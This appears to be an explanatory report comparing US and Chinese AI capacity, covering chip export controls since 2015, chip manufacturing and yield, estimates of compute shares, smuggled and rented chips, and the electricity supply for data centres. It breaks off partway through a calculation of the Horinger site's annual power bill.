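# US-China competition over AI: who leads in the main inputs, and can China make its own chips?

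## What does AI run on, and how did chips become the main point of dispute?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). No other country released as many as ten notable AI models in 2025, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by Rhodium Group, an American research firm that follows the Chinese economy. Both governments regard AI as a source of military and economic strength, and each tries to secure the inputs it requires. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese companies, with heavy state support, are trying to make both at home.

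### Five inputs

Compute is the computing power available for training models (creating them) and for inference (running them for users). Electricity powers the chips and their cooling equipment. Money pays for the chips, data centres and staff. Researchers and engineers work out how to train a model and keep tens of thousands of chips working together during training. Models learn from data, and both the kind and the quantity matter. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *The Weakest Link* that a model needs trillions of tokens (fragments of text) for general knowledge, millions of curated examples for following instructions, and millions of solved problems or interactive environments for advanced reasoning.

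Plenty of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. Good researchers, for example, can reduce the need for chips. A change that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI made to the architecture of its Kimi K3 model reportedly made training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% additional compute. Money helps less when chip sales are banned. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that the firm had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips (quoted in Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*).

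Chips are also easier for foreign governments to withhold than the other inputs. The best AI chips pass through a few companies, nearly all of them in the United States or countries aligned with it, and governments there can stop a sale. China generates its own electricity, educates its own engineers and collects its own data, and Washington can do little about that.

### What an AI chip is and who makes it

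People use the word "chip" for both a single piece of silicon, called a die, and the finished package that goes into a server. The package's two main parts are a logic die, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies that hold the data and feed it to the logic die. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the two parts sit side by side on an interposer, usually another piece of silicon, which carries dense copper wiring. The short distance allows thousands of parallel connections, far more than a circuit board could offer. Without them, the logic die would be idle much of the time for lack of data.

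A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, about the size of a large postage stamp. Designers who want more computing power in one package therefore join several dies. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

How much a logic die can do depends heavily on its process node, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make it. Nodes are named in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 3 nm, and a smaller number means more transistors (the tiny switches that carry out computations) in the same area. The names no longer measure any particular part of the chip, so processes are better compared by transistor density. Epoch AI gives about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for the 3 nm-class process used to make Nvidia's newest chips, and 113 million for the best process in mass production in China.

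Yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, also matters. Defects are spread more or less evenly across a silicon wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. In the simplest model, the yield is *e*<sup>−DA</sup>, where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. If a factory left 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 26% of 665-square-millimetre dies would have no defects, compared with about 45% of 400-square-millimetre dies. Those are roughly the die sizes of two successive Huawei chips, the Ascend 910C of 2025 and the Ascend 950 of 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield as it came to rely on a Chinese factory with a less mature process.

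No single company makes a chip from start to finish. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, by the journalists Kwang and Lee, describes how suppliers purify quartz, form it into cylinders of silicon, slice these into wafers, and ship the wafers to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry builds up the circuits in many layers. Other plants, many of them in Asia, cut the wafers into individual chips, then package and test them. Four kinds of company matter most for AI chips.

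| Step | What the companies do | Leading firms outside China | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Lay out the circuits and write the software that runs on them | Nvidia (US) | Huawei |
| Foundry | Manufacture the logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| Memory | Make and stack the memory dies for HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT |
| Machines | Supply the tools that foundries and memory makers use | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), KLA (US) | Naura, for tools other than lithography |

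Some of these markets have very few suppliers. Rhodium Group estimates that SK Hynix and Samsung hold roughly 85% of the HBM market and Micron the remaining 15%. In lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light, only ASML sells machines that use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export restrictions keep them out of China. American and allied firms also monopolize specialist chip-design software.

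Because companies in different countries divide the work of making a chip, it can be hard to say which country the chip comes from. Huawei designed the Ascend 910C and sold it as its best AI chip in 2025, but Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Figures for Chinese chip output may therefore include many foreign-made components, some of them smuggled or stockpiled.

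### Counting chips and counting compute

Counting chips is a poor way to measure computing power, because one model of chip may do many times the work of another. Analysts instead use the H100-equivalent (H100e), a unit based on the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. They divide a chip's rated processing power by that of the H100, then multiply by the number of chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is on course to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, or about one Huawei chip for every four of Nvidia's. But Nvidia's chips are more powerful, averaging almost 4 H100 equivalents (H100e) each, while Huawei's average a little under 0.6. Nvidia's chips total 23 million H100e and Huawei's 880,000, so Huawei's output provides less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's.

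The H100e is a crude unit because it leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for instance, does about half the arithmetic of an H100 but moves data to and from memory at a comparable speed. A model writing an answer must read its stored parameters over and over, so memory speed often limits how fast it can write, and the 950DT may perform better at this task than its H100e figure suggests. But Nvidia's software is far more mature and keeps more of the chip busy, and Epoch AI judges that, on balance, Huawei's real performance is probably lower than a comparison of specifications implies.

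### The dispute over chips, 2015 to 2024

American worries about Chinese computing predate chatbots and began with nuclear weapons. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on its Entity List, a register of foreign bodies that exporters may supply only under special licence rules. One of them, the National University of Defense Technology, had built its Tianhe supercomputers with American processors, and US officials believed the machines were used for nuclear explosive work. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, recounts the episode.

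Three months after that listing, on 8 May 2015, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued an industrial plan called *Made in China 2025* (2015). It aimed to raise Chinese manufacturers' share of the world market and reduce the country's dependence on foreign goods. The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China’s Industrial Policies* also lists goals for 2035 and a 2049 goal of leading global manufacturing. Chips were one of the harder targets. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found mixed results in integrated circuits in its review, also titled *Made in China 2025*. It blamed strong incumbents, very large upfront investment and tightly held intellectual property.

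The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) restricted sales to Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States from 16 May 2019. Anyone selling them goods or technology subject to US export rules now needed a licence, and officials would review applications with a presumption of refusal. The bureau cited a criminal indictment on 13 counts, which included supplying goods and services to Iran in breach of US sanctions. AI was not among its stated reasons. The consequences for AI came later, as Washington gradually cut Chinese designers off from foreign foundries, a process that Rhodium Group says began in 2020.

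On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its export controls from individual Chinese companies to China as a whole. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau said it aimed to restrict China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips. The rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment for making such chips, and took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October. (Ostrovsky dates the chip controls to 2023, but they were part of the 2022 rule.) The bureau gave mainly military reasons: faster decision-making, autonomous weapons and the simulation of nuclear explosions and missiles. It also cited the use of AI to monitor and track Chinese citizens.

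Most of the relevant factories are outside the United States, so the rule used a legal provision called the foreign direct product rule. This applies American export law to a chip made abroad if the chip is the product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant whose major components are products of such technology or software. A foundry in Taiwan that uses American tools therefore needs a US licence to make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer. The bureau applied a similar provision to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese plants produce advanced chips, even when they cannot tell what the chips are for.

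The 2022 rule identified restricted chips partly by interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others, so it did not cover some chips with fast arithmetic but slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the bandwidth test on 17 October 2023 (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the existing limit on total performance or a new limit on performance density, meaning performance relative to the area of silicon. The density limit made it harder to get round the performance limit by using several smaller chips. The revision also covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in any country.

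The chip rule took effect on 17 November 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule's full text from the Bureau of Industry and Security, includes replies to public objections. Some companies had complained that the 2022 controls gave them no time to prepare. The bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that products from other countries, including China, would replace American ones. The bureau said it shared the concern about controls that the United States imposes alone, but it kept the controls in place.

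On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) also announced controls on 24 further types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and the addition of 140 names to the Entity List. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, by the think tank CSIS, put HBM first among the package's eight main actions. Two of the three HBM suppliers are in South Korea, so a ban on American memory alone would have achieved little. The bureau therefore used the foreign direct product rule again to cover memory made abroad.

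The stated purpose had also changed. In 2022 AI appeared as one of several military uses of advanced computing. Two years later the bureau said its two main objectives were to slow China's development of advanced AI with military potential and to impair its development of its own chip industry. The next administration reopened part of the trade in finished chips, but it remained unclear whether China could do without that trade.

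### How analysts keep score

Who is ahead overall depends a good deal on which categories are counted. Rhodium Group compares China with a bloc it calls the "G7+", made up of the G7 countries, the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan and four others, across eight layers of technology. It rates China dominant in critical raw materials and in connected devices such as phones and drones, and ahead in energy. It rates the bloc dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, gives it a slight edge in communications networks, and rates the two sides even in AI models. The bloc therefore leads in four layers and China in three, but the bloc's lead depends on TSMC, ASML and other firms that are not American. Americans for Responsible Innovation counts just four inputs. It gives compute to the United States and thinks China may have the advantage in energy, data and talent,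 though it concedes that the United States still led in attracting elite researchers as of 2022 and collects more data worldwide. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Ostrovsky that the United States clearly leads on most metrics. All such tallies treat the categories as equally important, which fits poorly with Americans for Responsible Innovation's own maxim that an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input. If the maxim is right, what matters is which input each country runs short of first. Rhodium Group says this is advanced chips for China, which has electricity to spare, and power for data centres elsewhere.

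## How much AI computing power does each country have?

The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, according to Epoch AI, which in October 2026 began publishing a tally of where the world's AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of the compute supplied in that period at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Other published figures for China's share range from 5% to 21%, mostly because they count different things. Some of China's compute is also hard to track because it was smuggled in or sits in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

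### Where the chips have gone

The US government publishes no national total for AI compute because private companies own most of it and measure it in different ways (The Star, *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, 2026). Epoch AI starts with customs records of each country's imports, then adds data on domestic production, because chips made and installed in the same country don't appear in those records. This method depends on honest customs declarations. If a server enters Malaysia legally and later moves to China undeclared, its compute may be counted in Malaysia's total instead of China's.

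The American share has been rising. It was 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to yearly Epoch AI figures republished in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. The share has risen partly because American companies are buying so many chips. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about as much computing power as all of China had at the end of 2025. Nvidia's official sales to China also stalled. In April 2025, Washington restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Washington relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

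Banyan Hill reports that China received an estimated 18% of the world's AI chips over the period, but under 10% of the compute. The average chip in China therefore has only about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

China's AI chips are weaker on average than America's, in large part because many of them are Nvidia H20s. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, rates Nvidia's H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20. Chinese buyers spent nearly $18 billion on H20s before the April 2025 restriction, but got the computing power of only about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Since the H200 and the H100 do arithmetic at the same speed, the buyers must have received well over a million H20s. Huawei's chips are also weaker than an H100 on average, while American buyers have moved on to Google's TPUv7, which is equivalent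 to 2.3 H100s, and to Nvidia's newer and still faster chips. The H20's fast memory makes up for some of the difference in inference, but replacing one large training cluster would take a great many H20s.

### Why China's share can be 5%, 10% or 15%

Epoch AI has published three different shares for China: the 10% from customs and production data, just over 5% in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and 15% from a list of large computing clusters that it compiled up to May 2025. The 21% comes from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who gave it at a conference covered in Global Times' *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026).

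| What the figure counts | Date | China | United States | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute supplied to each country, whoever owns it | 2022 to mid-2026 | about 10% | 72% | Compute that Chinese firms rent abroad; some undeclared shipments |
| AI compute that each country's companies own, wherever it is | End of 2025 | just over 5% | over 70% for the five largest owners alone | Smuggled chips; rented compute |
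| Performance of known AI clusters | May 2025 | 15% | about 75% | Every cluster missing from the list |
| Computing capacity in general | 2026 | 21% | 46% | Nothing in principle, but it includes ordinary servers |

The estimates in the first two rows are closer than they look. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the whole world had about 20 million and Chinese companies about 1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is another 660,000, or about 3% of the world's compute. Adding them brings China's share to a little over 8%. The ownership figure also leaves out smaller Chinese designers, since it counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips for China. An estimate that includes domestic production should include them. Differences in date and method could easily account for the rest of the gap.

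The 15% is the weakest of Epoch AI's three figures as a guide to the present. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same kind of data, warned that the Chinese entries covered only verified systems and were lower-bound estimates. China's true share could still be higher or lower than 15%, because a list of this kind misses American clusters too. If it misses a larger proportion of American computing power than of Chinese, the 15% is too high. The figure also predates the American buying of late 2025 and 2026.

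China's government publishes national totals. The National Data Administration counted 1.59 million petaFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. (A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations per second.) The industry ministry counted 2.185 million petaFLOPS (2,185 exaFLOPS) at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to Lin and Zhang (2026), *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*.

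Converting these totals to H100e requires an assumption about numerical precision, because an H100 manages about one petaFLOPS on 16-bit numbers and about two on 8-bit numbers. The end-2025 total would equal roughly 1.6 million H100s if it was measured at 16-bit precision, or 800,000 at 8-bit. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production by then, which falls between the two. The official count therefore gives little reason to suspect that outside analysts have missed a large stock of Chinese chips. If the two agencies count in the same way, capacity growth also appears to have slowed, from roughly 100% in the second half of 2025 to 37% in the first half of 2026.

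Other sources give a much wider gap than seven to one. The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. A study by the Institute for Progress has the same number, but according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the study's figure refers to compute for training. Both ratios could be right if China devotes more of its compute to inference, or if many of its chips sit in clusters too small for large training runs. A ratio of 16 to one for all AI compute is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data.

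### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of all the compute in China then, and comparable to what the American developer xAI had. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

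The interval is wide because the evidence covers only the cases that came to light. Epoch AI counted almost 300,000 H100e of allegedly diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations. Roughly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and press reports on the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but investigators surely missed many others. Epoch AI assumes that they detect about a quarter of all diversion, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Most of the uncertainty in this part of the calculation comes from that assumption.

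Epoch AI also estimated smuggling from evidence inside China, multiplying the number of dealers that journalists had found by the volume each might handle. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100e, against about 530,000 from the diversion cases. The two estimates overlap, which is somewhat reassuring. But the dealer count follows a method that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used to estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, built on that figure to reach 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. The three published estimates therefore share much of their reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Epoch AI's estimate is the highest mainly because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips were recent models. It estimates that the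 yearly volume tripled, from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap does not prove smuggling, because countries' trade records often disagree for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. If the servers missing from Malaysia's records cost as much per unit of compute as those in the Supermicro case, they would hold about 180,000 H100e, and Malaysia alone would account for over a quarter of the median estimate.

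The smuggled chips added far more computing power per dollar than the legal ones. The $2.5 billion of smuggled Supermicro servers held an estimated 141,000 H100 equivalents, nearly two-thirds of what China got from its $18 billion of legal H20s.

### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China. US law generally allowed this until Washington introduced a licensing rule in November 2026. Tencent, an internet company, agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a Japanese cloud provider (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). At a little over two H100e per chip, that is about 35,000 H100e. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres.

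The amount of computing power China rents through the cloud is uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the lower figure much more likely. The upper figure is a ceiling on what might be available after American labs have taken their share. Later estimates for 2026 are not far above the lower figure. The Institute for Progress put Chinese use of foreign cloud services at 1 million H100e for 2026 and expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, a forecast that predates the November rule. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts it at about 1.2 million in November 2026.

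Much of this capacity is new. ChinaTalk, working from Epoch AI's data, finds that sites in Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor account for about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. ChinaTalk infers who the tenants are, partly from company accounts, so an error about one large customer would change the total considerably. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the rented pool, but the US Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them.

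China's 10% and 5% shares exclude this rented compute, because chips in Johor count towards Malaysia's imports and belong to whichever company bought them. Estimates of all the compute that Chinese companies can use, including rented and smuggled chips, vary widely. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compared two estimates that its analysts had reached separately, 2.7 million H100e from counting chips and 2.8 million from estimating how much computing China's AI services need. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. Its author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, and the total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

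The Institute for Progress puts China's AI computing power at 4.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) for late 2026. In ChinaTalk's newer model, rented compute makes up about a fifth of China's supply, which implies a total of around 6 million H100e, though ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative. Even the higher total is about a quarter of what Nvidia alone is on course to produce in 2026.

By ChinaTalk's count, rented chips provide a fifth of the total compute but a third of the compute suited to training the most advanced models, because they are newer than most chips in China and sit in much larger clusters.

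### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei has built one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draws 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and has cost $6.4 billion. That is 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. Colossus 2 would therefore have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, as much as China had acquired through all legal channels by the end of 2025.

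Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips at Horinger, so Epoch AI estimated the number. It measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat the equipment could remove and therefore how much power the buildings could use, and then estimated the chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the result as about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. It adds that Epoch AI compared its power estimate with the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). The comparison supports the rough size of the site but cannot show how many of the racks are full.

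Horinger is growing quickly from a low base. Its capacity rose from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 41,000 by May 2026, then nearly doubled by August. Epoch AI expects it to reach 104,000 by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. A sister site at Wuhu, in eastern China, may reach about 151,000 in December 2027. Both sites would still be well short of Colossus 2's current capacity.

The size of single sites matters because the chips in a training run each handle part of the model or data and must repeatedly exchange results, so slow connections leave chips idle. Ten thousand chips scattered among twenty companies cannot easily take part in one run. According to Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese-made chips were spread across many developers and prone to defects, which made large-scale training much harder, though not impossible.

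Concentration matters less for other work. A company can answer users' questions from many small sites, since each answer needs only a few chips. Research also consists largely of experiments smaller than a final training run. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments, and in 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research and inference. Horinger is still large enough to train a serious model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that 1 million H100e could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. By that measure, Horinger could support about two. The difficulty for a Chinese developer is doing this while also running experiments and serving customers.

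Epoch AI's median estimates are that in December 2025 OpenAI used computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. That means OpenAI alone was using almost as much as all of China had, including smuggled chips.

China could in principle make up some of the difference by pooling its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that a country's strength in AI depends on how much compute it concentrates in a single project. In its scenario, China starts with 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of it into one national project, which then has 10% of the world total, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American project. The 15% starting share now looks too high. With a 10% share, the same national project would have less than 7% of the world total. OpenAI already had about 8% at the end of 2025,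 and it has committed to spending roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025.

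## Who has the electricity, and does it decide the matter?

China has far more electricity than the United States, and some leading figures in American AI think this will eventually outweigh the American lead in chips. It has not done so yet, because China has too few AI chips to use the power it could spare. American companies can buy chips but may wait years to connect them to the grid.

### Supply and prices

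China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about a third of the world's output and 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. China also added 543 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity that year, according to official data in The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The United States added 53 GW, about a tenth as much, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The computing equipment in one of the largest AI data centres can draw about 1 GW.

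These are nameplate figures, which measure what plants could produce in ideal conditions. Of China's 543 GW, 315 GW was solar and 119 GW was wind, which depend on daylight and weather. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 but produced 22% of the year's electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). So a gigawatt of wind or solar produced roughly a third as much as a gigawatt of other capacity. At that rate, the 434 GW of new wind and solar will produce about as much as 70 GW of plants running around the clock.

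The ten-to-one ratio between the two countries still holds after this correction, because American additions were just as dependent on the weather. Solar, wind and batteries made up over 90% of them, according to WRI, an environmental research institute. The American total includes batteries, which generate no electricity and which China reports separately. The gap is even wider for plants that can run at any hour. China added about 93 GW of coal and gas, compared with 5.2 GW of gas in the United States.

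Most of China's new electricity already has a use. The International Energy Agency expects Chinese demand to grow by about 520 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) a year until 2030 (*The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*). But if China adds as much wind and solar in a year as it did in 2025, the new capacity would produce about 600 TWh annually. In theory, that would cover the growth in demand, and coal plants could then supply data centres. Rhodium Group says China has been adding roughly 100 gigawatts of coal capacity a year, and that most of its coal plants run well under half the time.

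China has plenty of power, but it isn't clearly cheaper than American power. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* says Chinese industry pays about half as much for electricity as large American firms. The IEA found the opposite for energy-intensive industries in 2025. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026), it says European prices were more than twice American prices but nearly 50% above China's, which means that Chinese heavy industry paid at least a third more than American heavy industry. The two claims may refer to different customers, and a data centre may pay neither price. The IEA's comparison is still the better guide because it comes from the agency's annual study of electricity markets.

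### Why American data centres are short of power

Data centres put much more strain on the American electricity system than on China's, mainly because the American system has otherwise grown so slowly. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that data centres' annual consumption will rise by about 240 TWh in the United States between 2024 and 2030, and by 175 TWh in China. That is about half of all expected growth in electricity demand in the United States, and about 7% in China. American demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades, according to Anthropic, so utilities and equipment makers had little reason to prepare for a boom.

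Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in November 2026 that the bank Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to need 97 GW by 2028 and to be 70 GW short. Even with gas generators, fuel cells and nuclear plants on site, the shortfall would be 33 GW. The 97 GW probably covers only new data centres, since about 49 GW of data centres are already running.

OpenAI has warned that the United States cannot keep its AI advantage if an "electron gap" with China persists. Elon Musk went further in January 2026, predicting that China would overtake every other country in AI computing power because electricity, not chips, was becoming the main constraint. investingLive reports that he expected China to generate about three times as much electricity as the United States in 2026, which was too high, since the ratio would be about 2.5 at recent growth rates.

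The United States has enough energy but struggles to get it to data centres. Works in Progress, a magazine about economic and technological progress, blames the backlog in connecting new data centres and power plants to the grid. Grid operators must first study how each project would affect power flows and whether the network needs upgrading. The median wait to connect a power plant has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Equipment is also scarce. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from DRI, a research institute at New York University, says that buyers now wait four or five years for transformers, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. It also says that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data centres planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation. China is the largest producer of the scarce equipment.

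Local politics adds to the delays. After regulators blocked a permit for the gas pipeline to a large New Mexico data centre, the cloud company Oracle warned the developer in September 2026 that it would postpone payments if the site did not open in 2028 as planned. In Texas, the election of the Democrat Gina Hinojosa as governor has made the rules for new projects less predictable, according to DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026).

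There is less evidence about connection times in China. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and reported that people there considered energy a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). This is a visitor's impression rather than a measurement of waiting times, but it is consistent with the figures on idle coal plants.

American developers have found ways to power data centres without relying on the grid. At Colossus 2, the owner installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the site's generating capacity at about 1.3 GW. Other companies are converting old aircraft engines into generators. But gas turbines are scarce, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calculates that a site supplying its own gas power needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity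 than its demand, to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings in load. The agency expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States.

Some analysts think the problem is exaggerated. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a Duke University study found that existing American grids could take on roughly 100 GW of data centres without new power plants or lines, but only if the data centres cut their consumption during the few hours a year when the grid is under most strain. That would more than cover the shortfall Morgan Stanley estimated. Four Epoch AI researchers also argued, in a December 2025 essay listed in Epoch's *AI energy use*, that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

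Recent construction gives them some support. Between 19 October and 5 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded almost 600 megawatts (MW) of new capacity at five American sites and 160 MW at two Chinese ones. The American shortage delays projects and makes them more expensive, but the country is still adding AI data centres faster than China.

### How much power the chips need

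Chips made with older manufacturing processes generally use more electricity for the same work, because larger transistors need more energy to switch. Dividing a site's IT power (the power capacity for its computing equipment, excluding cooling) by its computing power in H100e gives an estimate of how much more.

In August 2026 Huawei's Horinger site had 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kilowatts (kW) for each H100e. For the same month, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e, or 0.85 kW each. Horinger therefore needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same nominal computing power. Other sites show a similar divide:

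| Site | Country | IT power | Computing power | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | United States | 210 MW | 293,000 H100e | 0.7 kW |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 0.8 kW |
| Colossus 2 | United States | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 0.85 kW |
| New Carlisle | United States | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 1.3 kW |
| Horinger | China | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 2.1 kW |
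| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | China | 118 MW | 48,000 H100e | 2.5 kW |
| Wuhu | China | 197 MW | 53,000 H100e | 3.7 kW |

Wuhu does worst partly because it contains about 84,000 of Nvidia's H20s, which have weak arithmetic by design.

These numbers are all estimates rather than meter readings. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Horinger ratio also depends partly on Epoch AI's assumptions about the efficiency of Huawei's chips, which it used to estimate the site's computing power. But a comparison of complete server systems gives a similar result. Rhodium Group cites an analysis in which Huawei's flagship system for the Ascend 910C needed 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing power.

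Huawei's next chips may not narrow the gap in power used per H100e. Epoch AI expects a new building at Horinger, equipped with the Ascend 950DT, to add 37,000 H100e and 135 MW by early 2028, or about 3.6 kW per H100e. In practice, the penalty should be smaller for inference, where the 950DT's fast memory helps.

The extra electricity costs surprisingly little. Suppose that Horinger runs at full capacity all year, that cooling and other overheads add 40%, and that power costs $80 per megawatt-hour, the most that Rhodium Group allows for in its estimate of China's available supply. The site's annual bill would be:

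170 MW × 1.4 × 8,760 hours × $80 ≈ $167 million

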